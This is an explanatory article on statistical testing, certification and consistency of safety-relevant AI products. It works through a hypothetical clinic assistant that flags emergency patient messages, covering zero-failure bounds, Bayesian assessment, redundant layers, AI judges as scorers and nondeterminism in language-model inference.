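# Pre-launch testing and certification of safety-relevant AI products: predictability, consistency and drift

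## What a passed test is supposed to show

Pre-launch testing of an AI product gathers evidence, before anyone depends on the product, that it works and will keep working. It matters most for safety-relevant products, meaning those whose errors can injure people or cause serious loss, such as software that looks for tumours in scans or warns pilots away from closed taxiways. Regulators and large buyers ask makers for this evidence in advance, and much of it comes from test suites, which are collections of fixed or generated cases with rules for scoring. The maker runs the suite before release and again after a change.

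A pass shows how a product behaved during the test, but the buyer cares about how it will perform in the months and years afterwards. Engineers call this reliability. Electropedia's *reliability* (2015), an entry in the standard vocabulary of electrical engineering, defines it as the probability that a product performs as required over a given period under given conditions. Adams, in *RELIABILITY*, a short NASA teaching note, identifies four parts of the definition (probability, intended function, period and conditions) and treats a claim that lacks any of them as incomplete.

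His worked example shows why an average is not an adequate substitute. Two manufacturers sell devices with an average life of 100 hours. Manufacturer A's devices fail at a constant rate, so the chance that one of them survives a 10-hour job is e^(−10/100), about 0.905. The lifetimes of Manufacturer B's devices follow a bell curve around the average with a standard deviation of 40 hours, so the chance is 0.988. Over that job, A's devices fail about eight times as often as B's.

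A product's operating conditions need to be defined as carefully as the period. They are the cases and circumstances that arise in use, and how often each occurs.

### An assistant that reads patients' messages

Suppose a group of clinics wants to buy an assistant that reads patients' text messages as they arrive and flags those that describe an emergency. A nurse looks at flagged messages within minutes. The rest wait until someone has time, which may be the next working day.

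In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen real tools for this job, or variants of them, on 2,000 messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Three physicians labelled every message without seeing the tools' answers and found a clinical hazard in 165 messages, about 8%.

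The assistant can fail by missing an emergency or by flagging a message that doesn't describe one. A nurse who reads a wrongly flagged message will spot the mistake in a minute or two. A missed emergency may leave someone with a heart attack waiting until Monday, and nothing in the queue distinguishes their message from the others. Basu and colleagues therefore set one of their two targets as a minimum share of hazards caught, however many false alarms that produces, provided a clinician reviews the flags. The acceptable miss rate depends on what the product is used for. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, point out that a rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis.

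The clinics also have to decide whether to calculate the failure rate over all messages or only over emergencies. A tool that overlooked every hazard in the Medicaid sample would have failed on 8% of messages and 100% of emergencies. They also have to decide how to score a response of "unclear, please look". In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) would count it as a success when a system detects that it has too little to go on and hands the case to a person. That seems right for a vague message, but an assistant that did it with most of the queue would be useless, so the clinics would want a cap.

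The period also matters. Suppose the clinics receive 1,000 messages a week and 80 of them are emergencies. If the assistant misses 1% of emergencies, and the misses are independent, the chance of a week without a miss is 0.99^80, or about 45%. A 1% miss rate therefore means at least one miss in more than half of all weeks.

### The argument from test to use

If the assistant does well on its test suite, its maker may conclude that it will miss no more than 1% of emergencies at these clinics over the coming year. That conclusion needs an argument connecting it to the test result. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) divide the case for trusting a system into claims, evidence and the argument joining them, and they think the argument is the weak part for AI systems that act on their own. Testers collect evidence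 from one version of a system, under specific conditions, at sampled points and with chosen measures. This evidence supports a claim about use only as far as each of these matches the real setting.

For the assistant, the argument needs six premises.

1. The maker tested enough cases for the failure rate it claims. Fifty emergencies, all flagged, are weak support for a claim about one miss in a hundred and almost none for one in a thousand.
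2. A case that passed once will pass again. If the assistant flags "chest tight since lunch, arm feels weird" today, it will flag the same words tomorrow.
3. Someone can recognise the failures that remain, in time to act. Either the assistant marks its doubtful answers, or users know which kinds of message it handles badly, or a nurse reads the unflagged messages soon enough.
4. The cases in the test, and the assistant's behaviour during it, match what happens in use.
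5. The product and its surroundings stay the same, or someone catches the changes. This was a problem long before language models. The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), guidance from the American regulator of medical devices, attributes 242 device recalls between 1992 and 1998 to software failures. In 192 of them the defect came in with a change made after the product's first release.
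6. Someone competent and independent has checked.

The premises play different roles. If nurses dependably catch what the assistant misses, the clinics can accept a higher miss rate, so recognising failures in time makes up for some weakness elsewhere. An outside check helps patients only indirectly, by giving the clinics a reason to believe the maker's other claims.

"Independent" has a fairly exact meaning here. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary of the international standards bodies, classifies checks by who carries them out. A first-party check is done by the maker, or by a consultant working under the maker's control. A second-party check is done by someone with a user's interest in the product, such as the clinics trying the assistant on their own old messages. The standard also puts regulators in this group, because they act for the public that uses the product.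 A third-party check is done by a body that is independent of the maker and has no interest as a user.

Certification is done by a third party; when the maker issues the statement itself, ISO/IEC calls it a declaration. A certificate is a statement by a named body that a specified product met specified requirements at a specified time. Each of those details limits what the certificate shows. For example, a genuine certificate awarded in March to the version then on sale, under a record-keeping standard, may have almost no bearing on whether the product misses emergencies in October.

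### What conventional software testing takes for granted

Testers of conventional software can usually rely on two things that make this argument much shorter.

Software testers work from a written specification. The FDA guidance defines one as "a document that states requirements", normally with the criteria for checking them, and treats complete and accurate requirements as crucial to validating the software. If the specification for a drug pump requires an alarm above a certain pressure, the tester knows the right result before running anything, and can try pressures just below the limit, at it and just above. Testers call the means of deciding whether a result is right a test oracle, and *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) notes that every software test needs one.

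They also behave repeatably. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) notes that traditional software produces the same output from the same input. One pass at a given pressure is therefore as good as fifty, and the tester can move on to new cases. (Some tests are "flaky", passing and failing with no change in the code, but programmers regard this as a defect to fix.) With conventional code, a tester can also measure what share of the statements and branches a suite has exercised, and can generally trace a failed test to a particular place in the code.

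Aviation takes this furthest. Its software standard, DO-178C, requires developers to trace in both directions between each requirement and the code that fulfils it. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) says this method assumes deterministic behaviour. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that the aviation guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software. They require a more rigorous development process as the possible harm grows, on the view that software faults are mistakes that careful people can find and correct.

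A trained classifier keeps one of the two supports. It is a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort its inputs, here into emergencies and everything else. If it stops learning before release, Pai observes, it will give an identical input the same answer every time, right or wrong. What it lacks is the specification. There may be some true rule that connects messages to emergencies, but nobody can write it down, and if they could, they would probably have programmed it directly. So the maker has to fall back on probability. In Pai's definition, slightly relabelled,

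$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} w(x)\,p(x)$$

where *x* runs over all possible messages, *w(x)* is 1 if the classifier gets that message wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and *p(x)* is how often the message turns up. The classifier supplies only *w*. The clinics' patients supply *p*. Suppose the classifier always misses one slang term for an overdose. Where one message in 1,000 uses the term, that adds 0.1 percentage points to the failure rate; at a clinic where one in 100 does, it adds a full point, with the same classifier. A failure rate without operating conditions attached doesn't mean much.

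A language model normally lacks both supports. It generates its answer piece by piece, choosing partly at random among likely continuations, so it may flag a message on one run and not flag the same message on the next. Engineers can suppress this variation by fixing the random seeds and controlling hardware and library versions, but Bisconti and Galisai warn that these controls often fail to reproduce the conditions of real use. On specifications, Huo and colleagues stress that a request may have several equally acceptable answers. They also find no widely accepted measure of how thoroughly a test suite has exercised an agent, a model that acts through software tools. When a test fails, according to Terragni, the cause may lie somewhere among billions of parameters, with no faulty line of code to correct.

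The missing specification is less of a problem for the message assistant than it would be for a model that drafts replies, because the assistant's output is a yes or a no and doctors can provide the right answer. Doctors sometimes disagree, though. When three physicians judged whether messages contained a hazard, their agreement was 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Basu and colleagues then settled the disagreements by majority vote and a senior arbiter. Agreement was high, but on some messages a "wrong" answer from the tool is one that a physician also gave.

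### What an accuracy figure leaves out

The figure makers most often report is average accuracy, the share of test cases the product got right. The Medicaid study shows how badly this can mislead when emergencies are rare. These rows follow from its published counts:

| Tool | Messages right | Hazards found (of 165) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags anything | 91.75% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted to put safety first | 91.4% | 3 | 10 |
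| Claude Opus 4.7, same prompt | 82.35% | 49 | 237 |
| Logistic regression on word frequencies | 16.5% | 160 | 1,665 |

All thirteen configurations were less accurate than a tool that flags nothing. The logistic regression, a simple statistical model, found nearly all the hazards, but it flagged 1,825 of the 2,000 messages and would have spared the nurses very little reading. The clinics probably want neither it nor Gemini. Accuracy puts Gemini ahead by about 75 points, but it treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which no clinic would do. If a miss is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, Gemini's weighted errors total 162*k* + 10 and the regression's total 5*k* + 1,665, so the regression does better once *k* passes about 10.5.

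Weighting the errors sensibly would fix that problem but would not settle any of the six premises. A percentage does not show the sample size, and only 165 of those 2,000 messages could have exposed a miss.

A percentage also doesn't show the pattern of failures. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. This is part of why they score consistency, robustness, predictability and safety separately. For example, two assistants might each catch 90% of emergencies. One misses every emergency written in Spanish and catches all the others. Once the clinics know this, they can send Spanish messages straight to a nurse. The other has a one-in-ten chance of missing any given emergency, so the clinics can't predict which messages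 need a nurse. Running it twice on each message would help, because if the runs were independent, both would miss only one emergency in a hundred.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases, even if the product stays the same. Basu and colleagues had a second, smaller set of 41 scenarios written by physicians, 27 of which contained hazards. On that set the logistic regression would score about 67% instead of 16.5%, assuming it caught the same share of hazards and cleared the same share of harmless messages as before. A maker who tested on the physician-written scenarios and quoted the result to the clinics would be giving them a correct figure for a mix of cases different from their own.

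The figure also applies only to one version of the product. Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim needs measured results for the exact configuration in use, and that a change to a prompt, model or tool requires a new test of whatever it affects. The 91.4% figure doesn't show whether an outside laboratory drew the messages at random or the maker picked them after seeing which ones the assistant got right.

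## Failure rates: how many clean tests support which claim

Suppose the maker runs the message assistant on a few thousand emergencies and it flags every one. This doesn't show that the true miss rate is zero, because an assistant that misses some emergencies can still pass a test by luck. But the maker can rule out any miss rate that would have given a clean run less than a 5% chance. The highest remaining rate is the 95% upper bound, and the first premise of the argument from test to use holds only if that bound is low enough for the claim.

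### The zero-failure bound

Let *p* be the chance that the assistant misses an emergency picked at random from those the clinics receive. It flags one such emergency with probability 1 − *p*. If the cases are independent, it flags all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The bound is the value of *p* at which this probability has dropped to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

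Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.00. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A run of 3,000 emergencies without a miss therefore supports the claim "at most 1 miss in 1,000". To support "at most 1 in 100,000", the maker needs about 300,000 emergencies without a miss.

The clinics wanted a miss rate of at most 1%, and supporting that claim takes 299 emergencies without a miss. Harmless messages don't count towards *n*, and only 165 of the 2,000 messages in the Medicaid sample were emergencies, so a tool that caught all of them would still have had an upper bound of 1.8%. At 80 emergencies a week, the clinics see 3,000 in about nine months and 300,000 in 72 years.

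The 95% means that if the true miss rate were 1 in 1,000 or worse, a clean run of 3,000 tests would happen at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the assistant meets the claim. If twenty makers submit assistants that all miss exactly 1 in 1,000, one of them will pass on average. The same goes for a single maker who tests twenty such variants and reports only the clean run.

The test can also fail good products. An assistant that misses 1 emergency in 10,000, a tenth of the claimed rate, has a 26% chance of failing by missing at least one of 3,000 cases. To have a 95% chance of passing, an assistant can miss only about 1 in 58,000.

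A classifier can pass a zero-failure test by flagging more cases. In *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) apply this kind of test to software that estimates customers' ages at self-service tills. They raise the cut-off age until every under-age customer in the test falls below it, then count the adults who would still get through unchecked. In a simulated test with 600 under-18s, the cut-off had to rise to 26.9 years, and 29% of adults would have had to wait for a shop assistant. A claim of "no misses" therefore means little without the false-alarm rate. The word-frequency model in the Medicaid study, for example, came close to having no misses by flagging nine messages in ten.

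### When a case fails

If the assistant misses one emergency, the tester has to find the value of *p* at which "no misses or one miss" becomes a 5% event:

$$(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1} = 0.05$$

For large *n* the solution is about 4.74/*n*, so a single miss raises the bound by more than half.

| Misses | Bound from 3,000 emergencies | Emergencies needed for "at most 1 in 1,000" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
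| 1 | 1 in 632 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 1 in 476 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 1 in 387 | 7,750 |

Fixing the fault and rerunning only the failed case does not justify reporting 3,000 out of 3,000, because the repaired assistant is a new product that the maker has adjusted to a case in the test. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes the stricter practice for nuclear protection systems, in which engineers take the system offline after a failure, fix it and start again with a new sequence of demands.

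The maker also cannot keep testing until the numbers look good. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, point out that an ordinary confidence interval holds for a sample size fixed in advance, and that stopping as soon as the interval looks satisfactory raises the true error rate. "Anytime-valid" intervals allow for this, but they are somewhat wider, so using them requires more test cases.

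### What the arithmetic assumes

The formula is valid only if each case is drawn independently. Suppose the maker has only 100 real emergencies and asks a language model to reword each of them 30 ways. If the assistant treats all versions of a message alike, the 3,000 messages count as 100 independent cases, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.1%.

The draws also have to come from the real operating conditions, which reliability engineers call the operational profile. A later section covers tests that don't match it. The product has to stay the same as when it was tested. The scoring also has to be right, because a miss scored as a success isn't counted as a failure.

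Test results may not be independent even when the sampling is careful. Salako and Zhao give the example of a driverless car that meets a sudden change in conditions and makes several mistakes in a row. A failure can also corrupt the software's internal state, which makes the next failure more likely. In both cases, a thousand test miles provide less information than a thousand independent draws would.

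### Rates too low to test

Aircraft makers need far lower failure rates than the clinics do. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours, so testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli add that test budgets for such systems rarely cover more than ten copies.

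The zero-failure formula leads to the same conclusion. To support a claim of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, the rate usually demanded of flight-critical systems, testers need three billion hours without a failure. Ray and Thakkar do the calculation for program runs and get roughly three billion runs, on the favourable assumption that none fails. Littlewood and Strigini also reached this conclusion in 1993, by a different argument. They reasoned that someone who starts with no strong opinion and watches a system run for a year without failing should give it about even odds of lasting another year.

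Engineers had hoped the history of repairs could shorten the test. The failure rate drops as programmers remove bugs, so a curve through the past rates might predict the rate of the latest version. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the curve continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the flight target, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear.

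Butler and Finelli's argument is about systems that respond many times a second. The required test time is much shorter for software that acts rarely and that testers can run fast. If the software handles one input an hour in use and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, Butler and Finelli calculate that testing would take 32 years. At one input a day, it would take about 16 months. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He reasons that standards are therefore unlikely to require such numbers, and that makers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

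The message assistant is one of the easier systems to test, since running it on 300,000 messages is a modest computing job. Most of the effort goes into judging whether each answer was right, a step Butler and Finelli mention only in passing. Physicians would have to read 300,000 emergency messages, and the maker may not be able to find that many.

### Miles on the road

Driving falls between the two. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation used that rate to calculate how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show that they were no worse. The answer is 3 divided by the human rate, or 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of only bounding it, would take about 8.8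 billion miles, because an estimate that precise needs nearly a hundred deaths.

Suppose a company's cars have driven 270 million miles without a death, just short of the 275 million needed to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than the human rate Kalra and Paddock used. The 95% upper bound on the cars' death rate is 1.11 per 100 million miles, slightly above that human rate. A single death in those 270 million miles would raise the bound to about 1.76.

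Injury crashes are much more common than deaths, so the same distance driven allows a firmer comparison with human drivers on injury rates than on death rates. But both rates are averages over all the roads the cars used, and may be a poor guide to how the cars handle an unusual situation such as a road closure. If several cars made the same mistake at one closure, that would look more like one shared failure than several independent ones.

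The 270 million miles support a weaker claim about the current version of the software if earlier versions drove some of them. Suppose ten versions each drove 27 million miles without a death. The pooled miles would give an upper bound of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles on the average rate across the ten versions, but the current version's own miles would give a weaker bound of 11. Applying the pooled bound to the current version requires an argument that it is no worse than the earlier ones.

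Salako and Zhao describe earlier studies that put this argument into mathematical form, in which the assessor states in advance how confident they are that the new version is at least as good as the old one. That confidence will often be reasonable, but it has to come from knowing what the engineers changed and testing the change, not from the old miles. Changes made after release introduced most of the software defects in the FDA's recall figures from the 1990s.

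### What an assessor knows beforehand

So far we have assumed that the assessor knows only the product's test results. In practice, assessors also know how the maker built the product and how similar products have performed. Bayesian statistics lets them use this knowledge. The assessor assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test, then updates these probabilities using the results. But hardly anyone can honestly specify the whole distribution.

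Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only one or two beliefs that they can defend, for example "I am 75% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000". Among all the prior distributions that fit those beliefs, the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the product.

Suppose the target is 1 failure in 10,000. The worst distribution consistent with that belief puts 75% of the probability on a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 and the other 25% just above the target. After *n* clean tests, the assessor's confidence that the product meets the target is

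$$\frac{0.75\,(1-10^{-5})^n}{0.75\,(1-10^{-5})^n + 0.25\,(1-10^{-4})^n}$$

This reaches 95% confidence after about 20,500 tests, compared with 30,000 under the zero-failure formula. An assessor who starts at 90% instead of 75% needs about 8,300. These savings are useful, but the number of tests still grows in proportion as the target gets stricter. For a target of one in a billion, an assessor who starts 75% confident that the failure rate is at least ten times lower than the target still needs about two billion tests.

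The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for an assessor who doubts this. Suppose the assessor keeps 75% on the good product, but puts 20% on a bad one with independent tests and 5% on an equally bad one whose tests all succeed or all fail together. That last product has a 99.99% chance of a clean record, no matter how long the test is.

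With these numbers, confidence in the target rises from 75% to about 90% after 35,000 clean tests, then falls to 85% after 100,000 and 43% after 300,000. Confidence falls because even the good product fails once in 100,000 times, so it should have failed about three times in 300,000 tests. A spotless record of that length starts to be evidence that something is wrong with the test. Salako and Zhao mention that the cases may be unrepresentatively easy or the scorer may be overlooking failures.

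Salako and Zhao find that a few isolated failures can help in the long run, because they are evidence against the idea that all the tests pass or fail together. Each isolated failure still adds a great deal to the testing required, and consecutive failures add more.

However, if the software may have no faults at all, an endless clean record no longer reduces confidence, because faultless software would produce the same record. Salako and Zhao think an assessor could believe that a simple enough nuclear protection system may be faultless. They don't think an assessor could believe this of driverless cars, which rely on machine learning for a complex task, and it would be hard to believe of a language model that reads patients' messages.

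### Proving part of it

Proof can save much more testing where it is possible. If programmers prove that a program handles everything correctly except for a share *w* of its inputs, failures can only occur within that share. The overall failure rate is then *w* times the failure rate inside it. Ray and Thakkar show that for a target rate τ, testers need

$$n = \frac{3w}{\tau}$$

clean runs, all from the unproved part. For a target of one in a billion, proving all but a thousandth of the inputs reduces three billion runs to three million, and proving all but a millionth reduces them to 3,000.

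The tool combines proof with sampling. A solver tries to prove what the program does over a whole region of inputs, and where it can't, the tool runs the program on samples from that region. It found the exact rate for 59 of 126 programs from a public collection of verification problems. The tool handles programs that do fairly simple arithmetic on whole numbers, and its guarantee assumes that the frequency of each input is known exactly. A language model is far beyond what it can handle, but it may work on the ordinary code around one.

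For example, the maker of the message assistant could add a fixed rule that flags every message containing one of 200 phrases, such as "chest pain". A programmer can prove that no such message gets past the rule. If 90% of emergencies contain a listed phrase, *w* is 0.1, and to support the claim of 1 in 1,000 the maker needs 300 clean cases from the remaining 10% instead of 3,000 from all emergencies.

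The saving is smaller than it looks because only 8 of the clinics' 80 weekly emergencies fall in that tenth, so waiting for 300 of them still takes nine months. Ray and Thakkar mostly avoid this wait because their tool can generate inputs directly inside the unproved region. The maker would have to write test emergencies that avoid the usual words, then persuade the clinics that real patients write that way. The 90% is also an estimate, so the bound should include its uncertainty.

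### A second layer

Another way to reach very low failure rates is to back up one safeguard with another. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, the software-based primary protection system had a target of 1 failure in 1,000 demands, according to Salako and Zhao. The hardwired secondary system had a target of 1 in 10,000. If the two fail independently, they fail together on 1 demand in 10 million. Engineers can demonstrate the separate targets with about 3,000 and 30,000 clean tests, while demonstrating the combined rate directly would take 30 million clean tests.

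The weak point is the assumption that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli examine it for aircraft software in which separate teams write several versions of the same program, so that a bug in one version need not bring down the system. They conclude that no experiment can justify the assumption at the very low failure rates involved, and that the arguments for taking it as given are too weak.

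Suppose the clinics install two assistants, each of which misses 1 emergency in 100. If the misses are independent, both assistants miss the same emergency 1 time in 10,000. If the second assistant misses half of the emergencies that the first one misses, perhaps because both misunderstand the same slang, the pair misses 1 in 200. To tell these cases apart, the clinics have to test the second assistant on emergencies that the first one missed. Showing that it misses at most 1 in 100 of them takes 300 such emergencies, and the clinics would have to go through about 30,000 emergencies to find that many. Testing the pair together for a rate of 1 in 10,000 also takes 30,000, so the second assistant may improve safety without reducing the amount of testing needed to prove the improvement.

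Independence is especially doubtful when both layers run on the same language model. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that a systematic fault in a shared model, such as a weakness to certain hostile prompts, may make several layers fail at once. They say that using a different model in each layer only partly helps, because the leading models were trained on much of the same data.

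Each layer of their own design checks something different, and the system is safe only if all of them hold. When the layers tend to fail together, such a system fails less often than it would if they failed independently, so assuming independence overstates its failure rate. With a backup, one working layer is enough, and an emergency is missed only when both layers fail on the same message. If those failures tend to coincide, assuming independence understates how often emergencies are missed. For the clinics, a nurse who reads the unflagged messages every evening is probably a better second layer than another language model.

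### When another model does the scoring

Since physicians are slow and expensive, a maker may give the scoring to an automated judge, an AI model that marks another model's answers. If the judge notices only a share *t* of the misses, a clean record limits *t* times *p* instead of *p*, and the bound becomes

$$p \approx \frac{3}{tn}$$

With a judge that notices half the misses, 3,000 emergencies without a reported miss support only "at most 1 in 500".

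Some judges do much worse than that. In *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, Mouzouni (2026) had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, mark answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge, programming and film recommendation. GPT-4.1 saw no reference answers, and Mouzouni compared its verdicts with the correct results. It approved between 38% and 94% of the wrong answers, depending on the test and on which model had written them. If the message assistant's judge approved wrong answers at these rates, the claim of 1 in 1,000 would weaken to between about 1 in 620 and 1 in 60. Newer models may well be better judges, but a maker who relies on one has to measure how often it approves wrong answers on the maker's own task.

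Asking the judge several times hardly helped in the one case Mouzouni reports. On the film questions, a majority vote over up to 20 calls moved the share of approved answers from 73.6% to 72.8%. The judge's individual verdicts were right on only 60% of the questions, but it wrongly approved about as many answers as it wrongly rejected. The share it approved was therefore close to the true accuracy of 75.2%, which made the judge look trustworthy.

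The judge was also most likely to approve wrong answers from its own model. On the general-knowledge questions, it approved 86% of GPT-4.1's wrong answers, 50% of Mistral Small's and 38% of those from GPT-4.1-nano, a much weaker model in the same family. This may be partly because a stronger model's remaining mistakes are on harder questions, which are also harder for the judge. Either way, the judge is least useful for the mistakes that most need catching, which is similar to the problem with building two layers on one model.

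Judges also reject right answers. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, have a method that deals with both kinds of error. If *f* is the share of right answers that the judge wrongly rejects, a product whose true failure rate is α will appear to fail at the rate

$$\alpha' = f + (t-f)\,\alpha$$

They estimate *t* and *f* on a small set of human-labelled answers. The product passes if its apparent failure rate is below α′ by a margin that grows with the uncertainty in those estimates. In simulations with 100 human labels, 10,000 judged answers and a tolerated failure rate of 25%, this method beat using the human labels alone when the judge was good enough.

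The method works badly at the failure rates that matter for emergencies. Suppose a judge catches 90% of misses and wrongly rejects 2% of right answers. A flawless assistant then appears to fail on 2% of emergencies, and one that misses 1 in 1,000 appears to fail on 2.088%. To tell them apart, the maker needs a very precise estimate of *f*, the rate of wrong rejections. By the formula for the margin, this takes about 68,000 correct answers labelled by people, even with unlimited judged answers and an assistant that never misses. Physicians could have supported the same claim by scoring 3,000 emergencies themselves. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations may also lose precision when failures are rare.

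A more practical arrangement is to have physicians review only the answers the judge rejects, about 60 in 3,000 at that rate. Their review corrects the false rejections but doesn't catch the misses the judge approved. To estimate how many of those there are, the maker needs to test the judge on many known misses, and an assistant good enough to sell will have produced very few.

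## Consistency: the same case, the same result

A clean run of 3,000 fresh emergencies puts an upper limit on the assistant's average miss rate, whatever causes the misses. A random sample picks up both kinds of miss that may occur: messages the assistant always gets wrong, and occasional failures on messages it usually gets right. A claim about the average therefore doesn't depend on the second premise, that a case that passed once will pass again. Makers do rely on that premise for claims about particular cases, such as "it flags chest pain with a numb arm" or "we fixed the overdose message it missed in May".

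If the assistant used to miss that overdose message on one run in ten, it would still pass a single retest 90% of the time after a repair that did nothing. To rule out the old miss rate with 95% confidence, the maker has to run the same message 29 times without a miss.

### Two assistants that catch nine emergencies in ten

A product is consistent if it gives the same result when someone runs the same case again. Rabanser and colleagues measure this by running each task several times and recording the share of successes, *p*. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 1/4 when *p* is one half. Dividing by that peak and subtracting from 1 leaves 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which equals (2*p* − 1)². Outcome consistency is the average of this over all *T* tasks:

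$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t-1)^2$$

It is 1 if each task always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if every task is a coin toss.

Repeated runs can tell apart two assistants that both catch 90% of emergencies, one always missing the same tenth and the other missing any emergency one time in ten. Researchers call the chance of at least one success in *k* runs pass@k, and the chance that all *k* runs succeed pass^k. For eight runs:

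| | Misses a fixed tenth | Misses at random |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one run | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in eight | 90% | 99.999999% |
| Eight successes in eight | 90% | 43% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |

Pass@k is the right measure for a programmer who runs an agent eight times and keeps whichever attempt passes the tests. It assumes that someone can recognise the good attempt. The clinics could flag a message if any of eight runs flags it, but this would also increase false alarms. A harmless message with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each run has a 34% chance of at least one over eight runs. Pass^k fits work in which every attempt takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that approves a refund on three attempts and denies the same refund on two.

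Real agents fall between the two assistants. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software repair tasks. One of them, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average run, 52.9% at least once in five runs and 15.5% on all five. It therefore failed all five runs on about 47% of tasks and had mixed results on another 37%. A stronger model, Devstral-2, solved 63.5% on an average run and 49.1% on all five, with mixed results on 27%.

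These figures can't be worked out from the average success rate. If DeepSWE-preview had the same 34.4% chance of solving each task, it would have solved only 0.5% of them five times in a row. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) therefore calculates such measures for each task before averaging them.

With few runs per task, the consistency formula also overstates the product's consistency, because chance makes the results on some tasks look more uniform than they would over many runs. The bias is (1 − *C*)/*K*, where *C* is the true consistency and *K* is the number of runs per task. With five runs, the assistant with random misses would score about 0.71 on average instead of 0.64, and a coin toss would score 0.2 instead of 0.

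### Variation with the sampling switched off

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word). At temperature 0, the model always chooses the most likely token, so the same question should produce the same answer. But in September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines asked the model Qwen3-235B the same question 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued one way and eight another.

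The differences start with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives a set of eight numbers that produced 102 different totals when added in different orders.

The order of the additions changes because a server handles requests in batches, and its software splits up the sums differently for large and small batches. Many engineers had assumed the cause was parallel processors finishing at unpredictable times, but when Thinking Machines repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip, the results were identical to the last digit. Because batch size depends on how many other customers are using the server, a patient's message goes through slightly different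 arithmetic on a busy Monday than on a quiet Sunday. Usually this makes no difference, but when two possible next tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks, and the model builds the rest of the answer on that token.

Thinking Machines rewrote three of the model's basic operations so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. All 1,000 answers then came out the same, but the model ran more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an original slowdown of 61.5%, reduced to about 34% in SGLang, a widely used serving program. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a way to limit the slowdown to requests that need exact reproducibility, which it regards as a solvable engineering problem. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the fix deals with the arithmetic, and that deliberate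 random sampling also needs a fixed seed. SGLang accepts a seed with each request, so answers can be repeatable above temperature 0 too.

The fix only helps if whoever runs the server installs it, and a maker who rents a model from another company may have no say in that. It also only keeps results the same within one set-up. Thinking Machines notes that a different chip or software version may give a different result, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that users often don't control the hardware. Agents' results can also vary because of their tools, for example when a search times out.

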